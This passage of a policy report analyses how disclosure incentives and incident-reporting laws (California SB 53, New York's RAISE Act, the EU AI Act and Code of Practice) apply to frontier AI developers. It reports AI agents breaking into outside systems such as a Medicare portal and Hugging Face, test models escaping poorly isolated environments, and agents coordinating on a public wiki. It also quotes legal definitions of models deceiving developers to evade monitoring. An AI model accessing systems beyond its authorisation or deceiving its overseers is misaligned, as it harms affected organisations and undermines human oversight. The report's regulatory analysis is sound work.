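Danish reports of private aircraft wrongly entering runways show what a successful response might look like. There were 23 in 2002, when the authority began a safety campaign, then 52, 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. The initial rise probably reflects greater awareness, and the later fall may reflect fewer incidents, since the average number of reports of all kinds stayed high. The authority had traced most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so it knew where to act. But the counts alone can't rule out that pilots tired of reporting this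 mistake.

### When a company warns investors and then fails

A company can also suffer for being candid about its problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to state every year whether their internal financial controls work. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth*, examined 659 companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Only 134 had disclosed serious weaknesses in their controls beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they corrected their accounts that the weaknesses had existed.

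The companies that had given a warning fared no better afterwards than the others, and usually worse. American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the differences:

| Consequence | How much likelier for companies that had disclosed a weakness |
|---|---|
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
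| Replacement of top managers | 15–26% |
| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that its managers didn't know about it. Vagueness helps companies that stayed silent, because judging whether controls are adequate takes a lot of discretion, and they can say they made an honest misjudgement. The differences in penalties between the two groups remained after Rice and colleagues controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. The evidence was weaker for SEC enforcement than for the other penalties.

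The study covers only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, so it leaves out any company that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct its accounts. The result therefore describes people who report a problem and fail anyway, as in the second row of the invented table at the start of this section. It doesn't show whether people who disclose are worse off on average, though managers may still remember the failures better than the successes. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, found that only a minority of companies with such weaknesses admitted them in time, and that the share fell over the years.

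An AI company would be in a parallel position if it published a risk report admitting that its safeguards against cyberattacks were immature, and a cyberattack followed. A plaintiff could quote that admission, but would have less to quote from a competitor that had called its own safeguards "appropriate". Regulators who want candid reports would need to treat an early admission as a reason for leniency, and say so before companies decide what to write.

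### Making named managers responsible

Personal liability can also make people act. Since 2016, the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have presumed managers guilty unless they proved they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that presumption before it took effect.

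Most firms surveyed in a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, said the regime had improved conduct and made responsibilities clearer. Firms have obvious reasons to tell their regulator this, so the survey is weak evidence that fewer things go wrong. It is better evidence that managers know what they are responsible for. This matters for reporting because employees can then tell who needs to hear about a problem.

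The common complaint is about paperwork. A manager can't know in advance which steps will meet a standard like "reasonable steps", so lawyers advise keeping a file of meetings held, questions asked and assurances received. Some of this is useful, because a manager who must show that they asked about testing may actually ask. But the file can also become symbolic compliance, with staff writing assurances mainly to protect whoever receives them.

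A case at the British bank TSB shows the limits of such assurances. In 2018, the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. He had relied on the supplier's statements that it was ready without checking them closely enough. An AI executive who approves a release because a team says its testing was adequate would be relying on a similar assurance.

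Regulators also fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter. Personal liability therefore need not discourage reporting. Its effect depends largely on whether it falls on the person who reports, the person who ignores a report, or the person who tries to suppress it.

### Two security chiefs

The head of security at a technology company has a fairly similar job to a head of AI safety. Both know of more weaknesses than they can fix, and both may have to describe the company's precautions to outsiders.

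Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, learned in November 2016 that hackers had taken the data of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

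The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach, not of failing to prevent it, so in principle the verdict should make security chiefs more willing to tell the authorities. But it gives them less confidence that telling their chief executive about a problem is enough to protect them, because Sullivan had done so and was still convicted. A head of AI safety might conclude that an internal report isn't enough when an outside investigation is under way.

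The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds could instead discourage employees from reporting problems. In 2023, after Russian hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security. The fraud complaint cited internal warnings as evidence, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access set-up "not very secure".

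A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Security chiefs therefore have less to fear from this theory of liability than they did when the commission sued, although Brown spent two years defending himself. The judge found general praise of the company's security in blog posts and press releases too vague to mislead investors, but allowed a claim based on a web page that described specific practices, such as password and access controls. After the 2024 ruling, the safest legal course would be to keep public promises vague and internal criticism out of writing, which would make it much harder to find out whether a product is safe.

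### Records that help and records that hurt

Some technology companies have discouraged employees from creating or keeping records. In American antitrust cases, judges criticised Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically when it had a duty to preserve them. Evidence in those cases also showed that Google had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, which can keep the emails out of court. Current and former Meta researchers told Congress in 2025 that the company's lawyers had blocked or reshaped research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

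The Google evidence concerned competition law, and Meta disputes the researchers' account, so neither case shows that lawyers at frontier AI developers discourage records of catastrophic risk. No public documents appear to show this, but the incentive to discourage such records clearly exists. Good advice to avoid careless wording can easily turn into a habit of not writing things down, which an engineer can learn from requests like "please call me instead of emailing" without reading any policy.

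Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that records mostly help a careful AI developer. American courts decide negligence cases partly by asking what was reasonable, so a voluntary technical standard can acquire legal force. Kierans and colleagues cite the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose companion document on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They think a company without such a plan could be liable for any harm that follows. A company with good records could show that it had taken care, and might also get insurance and finance more easily.

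Their evidence comes from nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. For example, they cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator is governed can significantly reduce its liability. Nobody has measured this effect for AI developers. Rice and colleagues also found evidence to the contrary, and they measured what happened to companies instead of asking experts what would happen.

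The two results may both be right, because a record of a risk protects a company that acted on the risk and damages one that didn't. Suppose the file contains the engineer's email, a new cyberattack test dated two days later and a decision to delay the release. A court would probably take this as evidence of care. If the file contains only the email, the company would be better off in court without it. Most real files will fall between these two, with a risk that somebody discussed, partly reduced and then accepted. In those cases, a requirement to be "reasonable" gives the company little idea whether the record will help, so a clearer requirement would be most useful there. For instance, a regulator could state that it will not treat a recorded risk as evidence of a breach if the company also recorded how it responded and why it went ahead.

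As a different incentive, Kierans and colleagues propose capping AI developers' liability and linking the cap to certification of their safety practices. A 1957 American law similarly caps the liability of nuclear operators. With a cap, developers would have less to fear from keeping honest records, but victims of a very large accident would not be fully compensated.

### Where just culture draws the line

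Aviation handles blame through just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness and deliberate breaches but not honest errors. The psychologist James Reason, who developed the idea, rejected a no-blame policy because it ignores people who knowingly take dangerous risks. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, he wrote that organisations that had tried to decide which actions deserved blame judged only about 10% of those contributing to bad events as culpable. If staff believe that figure, most of them can report a mistake without expecting punishment.

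The guide separates four kinds of conduct:

- Human error is an unintended slip or mistake.
- Negligence is a failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.
- Recklessness is consciously taking an unjustified risk.
- An intentional violation is conduct whose result the person foresaw and went ahead with.

Under the policy that the guide treats as the basis of just culture, an employee who should have known about a risk but didn't is negligent and is not punished. An employee who knew about the risk and carried on may be reckless.

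After reading the engineer's email, the release manager knows that the test is missing, and knowledge distinguishes recklessness from negligence. The same policy that protects the engineer for reporting therefore exposes the manager and gives managers a reason not to ask about testing. A company could reduce this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as culpable and by protecting managers who write down an honest reason for going ahead.

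Reason's test for individual cases is a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Were they drunk or drugged? Did they knowingly break a workable procedure? Would an equally competent and motivated colleague have done the same thing in the same circumstances? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? An exact requirement makes the third question easy to answer, since a team that ran test T four days late either knew the deadline or didn't. If the requirement was only to "test adequately", there may be no procedure to break, and the decision depends mostly on the fourth question, which the guide calls the substitution test.

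The substitution test works well for a tired controller, because many other controllers do the same job and can say honestly whether they would have made the same slip. It works less well for a release decision in an AI company. The obvious substitutes are other release managers, who face the same pressure to launch. If all of them would have skipped the cyberattack test, the manager who skipped it is probably blameless under the substitution test. A court could still find that the manager breached the duty of care. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost.

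Just culture confines the uncertainty that makes people afraid to report to a smaller number of serious cases, but it can't remove it, because "reasonable", "unjustified" and "gross" are themselves standards. The choice of who judges those cases is therefore important. Denmark's incident investigators, who generally still work as controllers, decide whether a report shows gross negligence and so whether to tell management who wrote it. In Switzerland, prosecutors and judges decided, and three levels of court disagreed about Hummel. The guide suggests that companies could use a team drawn from safety, operations, management and personnel. Staff at an AI company would find it easier to trust a panel if most of its members' pay didn't depend on the launch.

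Companies could also state in advance which of their rules they expect staff to follow. The guide distinguishes "red light" rules, which nobody may break, from "yellow light" rules. Managers expect staff to break yellow light rules, but punish them for it if an accident follows. A testing deadline that every team misses before a big launch is a yellow light rule, and an engineer who reports missing it takes a risk that colleagues avoid by saying nothing. The company should either enforce the deadline or change it.

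The Danish law made most of the conditions for immunity exact. Before deciding to report, a controller can check whether 72 hours have passed and whether the event was an accident. Only gross negligence needs much judgement, and Danish investigators say it is extremely rare. An AI company could set similarly exact conditions for disciplining its own staff while keeping its testing requirements broad. But it could not promise immunity from the Attorney General, a securities regulator or a jury, so the people with most to fear from them, mainly senior managers, would still have a reason to avoid putting their doubts in writing.

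## When a company must report an incident to the authorities

An engineer who tells a manager that an AI agent has broken into somebody's computers has done about as much as the law can expect of one employee, but the company may then have its own duty to tell the authorities. AI safety law sets exact deadlines for these reports, in hours or days, but the conditions that start a deadline are worded much more loosely. Something must count as an incident, and the company must know about it.

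### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's copy of the act lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
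- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

New York copied this list almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). Except in the case of deception, a company has to report an incident only if someone has been harmed. For a catastrophic risk, the harm probably has to be very large, because the definition sets thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

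Most near misses therefore fall outside both laws. Danish air traffic controllers must report when two aircraft come too close together, even if nobody is hurt, but an AI agent could move through a hospital's network for a week without it counting as a critical safety incident.

New York nearly chose a broader definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as well as critical failures of a developer's controls. These counted as incidents even if nobody was hurt, provided there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Companies would have argued about what that phrase meant, but the definition would have covered warning signs as well as disasters. The current definition is easier to apply but leaves out most of the warning signs.

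SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. According to FindLaw, the definition in the whistleblower part of the act includes a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property. The reporting definition excludes such a theft, so a company would not count it when deciding whether to file a report, even though a court would when deciding which employees have special protection.

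The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, complains that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) deals with the separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly leaves out general-purpose models.

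The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. Under the Code's glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's definitions prevail over any other reading. A company could therefore argue that a breach is not a serious incident unless it also damages property, disrupts infrastructure or violates somebody's rights. The AI Office could reply that the deadline would be pointless if breaches didn't count as serious incidents, and it would probably have the better argument. It wouldn't need that argument for a breach that exposed personal data, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, which the Act's definition covers.

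### What starts the clock

None of these laws counts from the moment an incident occurs, which is sensible, since a company can't report something it doesn't know about.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved |
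| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company might discover an incident when an engineer sees strange traffic in a log, when the security team traces it, or when the lawyers conclude that it meets the definition. If the 15 days start only when the lawyers reach that conclusion, the company can postpone its deadline by reviewing the case slowly. A 15-day limit makes lateness obvious only if everyone agrees when the 15 days began. The "within one hour" clause in Chou and colleagues' contracts would have the same weakness if nobody knew when the hour started.

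New York's wording mostly fixes this. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred "or" of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did. The deadline can therefore apply even if the company's lawyers avoid reaching a conclusion. But the section does not specify that the earlier date governs, so a company that learned the facts on Monday and made its determination three weeks later could claim that its 72 hours began with the determination. A judge would probably reject this claim, because it would give the words about reasonable belief almost no effect.

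The AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay", which is a standard. The Code turns this standard into rules by setting deadlines for the companies that signed it. The deadlines apply even if a company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Meta did not sign the Code, so only the standard applies to it. Signatories may exceed the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not explain.

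All these triggers also give a company some reason not to look for incidents. A developer that keeps poor logs may never learn that its agent entered someone else's network, in which case the reporting deadline never starts to run. The Code reduces this problem by committing signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. SB 53 does less, but it does require a company's framework to describe how the company identifies incidents.

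The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. In the EU, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions.

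### One incident under three laws

Imagine that a large developer has signed the Code and sells a frontier model in Europe. In March 2027, after the RAISE Act has taken effect, the following happens:

- 1 March: During ordinary internal work, an agent running on the model breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and disrupts its appointment system.
- 4 March: An engineer notices unexplained traffic and flags it.
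- 9 March: The security team traces the traffic to the hospital and concludes that the agent probably caused the disruption.
- 20 March: The hospital tells the company that a delay in treatment seriously injured a patient.
- 29 March: The company's lawyers conclude that it lost control of the model and that this caused the injury.

| Law | Clock starts | Why | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as a cybersecurity breach | 9 March | The company knows its model was involved | 14 March |
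| RAISE Act | 20 March | The facts support a reasonable belief that loss of control injured someone | 23 March |
| SB 53, read strictly | 20 March | The company learns of the injury | 4 April |
| SB 53, read leniently | 29 March | The lawyers reach their conclusion | 13 April |

New York has the shortest deadline here, but the European report is due nine days earlier because its deadline is counted from the break-in, while the American deadlines are counted from the injury. If the patient had recovered unharmed, the company would have had nothing to report in either state unless the agent had also deceived the company.

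The duty to warn someone within 24 hours has a similar gap. It applies only if a "critical safety incident" poses the immediate danger. On 9 March, patients at the hospital may be in immediate danger, but the event does not yet count as a critical safety incident because it has not caused an injury. A sensible company would phone the hospital anyway, and a court might well interpret the law as requiring that call.

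The AI Office could also argue that, because of the engineer's message, the company already had grounds for suspicion on 4 March, which would make the European report due on 9 March. If the manager ignored the message and the security team never investigated, the company might learn of its model's involvement only when the hospital called. Whether it reported late would then depend on whether the law treats the engineer's knowledge as the company's.

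The contents of the reports also differ. A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it and whether the model was in internal use. The Code's initial report must also describe the harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. The company must then report the root cause no more than 60 days after resolving the incident. These later reports must also include data on near misses, but only as background to a serious incident.

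A company that worries about blame may hesitate to tell a government why an incident qualifies for reporting, for example because the company lost control of a model. California exempts these reports from its public records law. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts that this principle will hold in practice. METR notes that California's penalty for breaking a framework also applies when a large developer fails to report an incident. New York also treats failure to report as a violation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

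### Three disclosures in 2026

Several companies' AI systems entered other organisations' computers in 2026, and months often passed before outsiders knew.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government |
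| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| A similar breach involving Google | May | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it after a press report |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Any wait in that range would be too long under a 72-hour rule, and it would also be too long under a 15-day rule unless OpenAI found out on 26 August or later. For Anthropic and Google, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came after the company found out without a date of discovery.

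No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. Australia appears to have no equivalent of SB 53. Its privacy law requires an organisation to notify people of a serious data breach, but that duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data. If the agent did reach personal records, the duty fell on an agency that did not know about the access rather than on OpenAI, which did. SB 53 does not limit incidents by location, but nothing suggests that the access injured anyone or involved an agent deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged the episode at an Australian parliamentary hearing, and the inquiry does not appear to have published findings on it.

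The breaches in Anthropic's tests probably fell outside SB 53 as well. Help Net Security reports that a set-up mistake left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, so the models may not have needed to deceive anyone to reach it. The RAISE Act was not yet in force for any of the three companies.

The EU's reporting duty existed when these incidents happened, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission privately about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official was referring to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, not to Medicare. A private briefing isn't necessarily a formal report, and the official gave no date to compare with the Code's five-day deadline.

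Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is unreleased models. METR notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market. OpenAI had already released one of the two models behind the break-in. If it had released neither, it would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply, although the Code covers a model's "entire" lifecycle.

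OpenAI's later reports to the Commission also suggest that it is hard to tell which incidents must be reported. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as a shared noticeboard, and four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says OpenAI filed an incident report about this, though a Commission spokesman would not say when it was filed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

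The AI Office can act without waiting for companies to report incidents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

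A company may report an incident late because it was hiding something, but it may also have been slow to notice the incident, still working out what its agent did, or waiting for the victim to fix the security hole that the agent used. A company that searches its old logs after one bad incident will find others that are already months old, and its record will look worse than that of a company that never checked. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need more than the dates in the table, such as internal messages showing who knew what, and when.

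### Cruise and the report that left something out

An earlier case from driverless cars shows that a clear trigger and a short deadline don't guarantee an honest report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

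Since 2021, a federal order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within one day of receiving notice, and to update the report within ten days. This crash clearly qualified because it injured a pedestrian. "Notice" included unverified information from any source, even a news report, so Cruise could not have delayed the deadline by investigating first. Cruise reported the crash, but its first reports left out the dragging.

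Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. Its review, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Staff had planned to play a video without explaining it. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The review blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that the company intended to deceive them.

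The finding about intent deserves some scepticism because the companies under review paid for it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500. The penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were probably a small part of what the crash cost Cruise. California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that in Europe an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

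It was clear to Cruise's staff that the crash was reportable and when the report was due, but they left out the dragging, and a reader of the report could not have known it was missing. California's requirement for a "short and plain statement" would leave an AI company similar room to omit the worst part of an incident. The Code requires a company to describe the chain of events, so omitting a step as important as the dragging would be much easier to identify as a breach once somebody found the video.

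## Combining general duties with specific triggers

Cruise met an exact deadline with an incomplete report. Taken alone, that case might lead a regulator to write broader duties. OpenAI interpreted an unclear clause in a way that allowed a launch, which, taken alone, might lead a regulator to write tighter rules. Several designs try to combine broad duties with tight rules.

### Principles first, rules later

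In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise lawmakers to begin with high-level principles and add specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. One such principle, which Kaplow would call a standard, is a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how frontier developers apply the principles, while governments urgently build expertise. A few rules could come immediately, for example on what developers must report about their models.

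The main drawback is the amount of oversight required. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Without close oversight, companies judge for themselves whether they are following the principles, which is roughly the situation in California.

For each requirement, lawmakers have to decide how specific to make it and whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. How specific it can usefully be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' incentives match the public's. Who should write the details depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the details will need updating, whose interests match the requirement's aim, and whether a higher body can supervise a lower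 one.

Schuett and colleagues apply both choices to testing models for dangerous abilities. The vaguest requirement would call for adequate testing methods. A somewhat more specific one would require developers to test for named types of ability, involve independent testers and consider the results when making release decisions. The most specific would prescribe the whole testing regime. Schuett and colleagues favour staying near the vague end, even in technical standards, because testing is still "more art than science". The best way to draw out a model's abilities varies between models, and the developer's staff usually know most about it.

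The state of the science is a good reason to let developers choose their testing methods, but not to let them choose what to record about each test, because that doesn't depend on the science.

### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | Events since 2024 | Does it hold? |
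|---|---|---|
| A. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests | Mostly, though this particular risk is now well known |
| B. Many safety practices are immature | OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy in February 2026 | Yes for measuring danger, less so for isolating tests |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | OpenAI built new monitoring, but outside testers supplied important evidence about its models | Probably |
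| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | OpenAI's February reading permitted a launch, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone | Yes, with exceptions |
| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | The EU's AI Office can demand information and New York has created DIGIT, but California has no reviewer | Less than in 2024 |
| F. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | No regulator appears to have published a judgement on whether a frontier framework is adequate | Largely untested |
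| G. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Large developers have kept releasing models under the new laws | Yes, financially |

D has important exceptions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes paused training, safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and a decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to launch would have done less, although OpenAI made these changes after the break-in at Hugging Face. Schuett and colleagues also admit that D supports either approach, because a company that puts profit first may interpret a principle loosely or look for loopholes in a rule.

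G is true but less reassuring than it sounds. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can survive not knowing what "adequate" means, but in Calfee and Craswell's model that uncertainty may lead it to take less care.

This approach depends on regulators being able to judge test plans well. That seems plausible, since judging a test plan is usually easier than designing one. But regulators can still judge badly. New York City's officials missed most of what state auditors found in the same hiring audits.

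American nuclear regulators went the other way, starting with specific requirements for power plants and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. A government can therefore start with rules, but detailed rules can fail to prevent a major accident.

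The case for more rules now rests on lessons learned since 2024. For example, Anthropic's models reached outside systems because of a set-up mistake, and a rule could require a check that a test environment is offline without waiting for a mature science of evaluation. Such rules also suit a state with few expert staff. The case for discretion is strongest for thresholds and testing methods. OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it 16 months later, sooner than most legislatures could have amended a statute. Rules for basic precautions and records, with discretion over methods, would take account of both arguments.

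### If-then commitments

A company can limit its own discretion by promising to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing optional clauses with such promises. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in its policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's capabilities. An if-then version would specify when Anthropic must consult an expert, such as when a model scores within five points of a threshold.

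A specific trigger has the advantage of committing a company before it knows which model will be affected. However, the company loses some flexibility, because the trigger may turn out to be a poor sign of danger and delay a harmless model.

If-then commitments can fail because the trigger is disputed or because the required response is left open. OpenAI's Critical threshold has both problems, since its trigger is disputed and OpenAI decides when development may resume. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treated the Critical designation as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to admit all approved customers of its advanced security programme within weeks.

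This result may have been sensible. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. But an employee who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably not have predicted this result.

A company can also rewrite its own trigger, as OpenAI began to do in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just accepted new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, so the new text could well be stricter. If a company loosens a threshold, it could reassure outsiders by applying the change only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change. A company should also state what happens when the evidence is unclear, which OpenAI's framework did not do for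 autonomy.

### Standards with worked examples

Instead of fixing a condition in advance, whoever writes a requirement can keep a broad duty and show how it applies to particular cases. Guidance on "test adequately" might include three invented examples:

- A team tests the model with the same tools that customers will have. This is adequate.
- A team tests the model's knowledge of biology without the search tool it will have at release. This is inadequate, because the tool could supply what the model lacks.
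- A team trains the model further after testing it and keeps the old score. This is adequate only if the team can show that the training was too slight to affect the result.

The third example is the most useful because it gives a reason that staff can apply to cases nobody wrote down. An engineer can also point to the second example without arguing about what "adequate" means. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) suggests similar guidance on discrimination. The European Commission could decide that a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores calls for investigation in a system that evaluates jobs, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care.

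Someone has to keep the examples current. A team that wants to launch will compare its case to the most lenient example, and staff may treat the examples as a complete list. In the editing experiment, people worked better with examples than with vague instructions, but nobody appears to have tested this with a safety requirement.

### Technical standards that presume compliance

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards for much of its detail. For example, it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, and leaves the provider to judge what that involves. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standard is voluntary, so a company with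 a better method can use that instead, but it must show that its method meets the requirements.

Some standards are exact enough to provide certainty. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a Commission specification for diagnostic tests for diseases such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to measure and the scores a test must reach. AI standards are much vaguer. Engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, but they must test most machine-learning systems as a whole, and good results on a million cases may not predict the next one. Standards bodies are also reluctant to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable, because they think they lack the expertise and authority.

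The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The rest are still in development. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), said that the legislation is very broad and that the standards are meant to give companies "a very clear list" of ways to comply.

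The EU responded by postponing the duties. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the duties for uses such as hiring begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay is meant to give time to put the standards in place. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it only postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without changing them. The opposite complaint is also fair, because a duty postponed until its details are ready protects nobody in the meantime.

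Frontier models do not yet have a route to the presumption of conformity. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the Code of Practice, but only harmonised standards carry the presumption, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Signing the Code therefore gives a company good evidence that it tried to comply, but the AI Office can still find that it did not.

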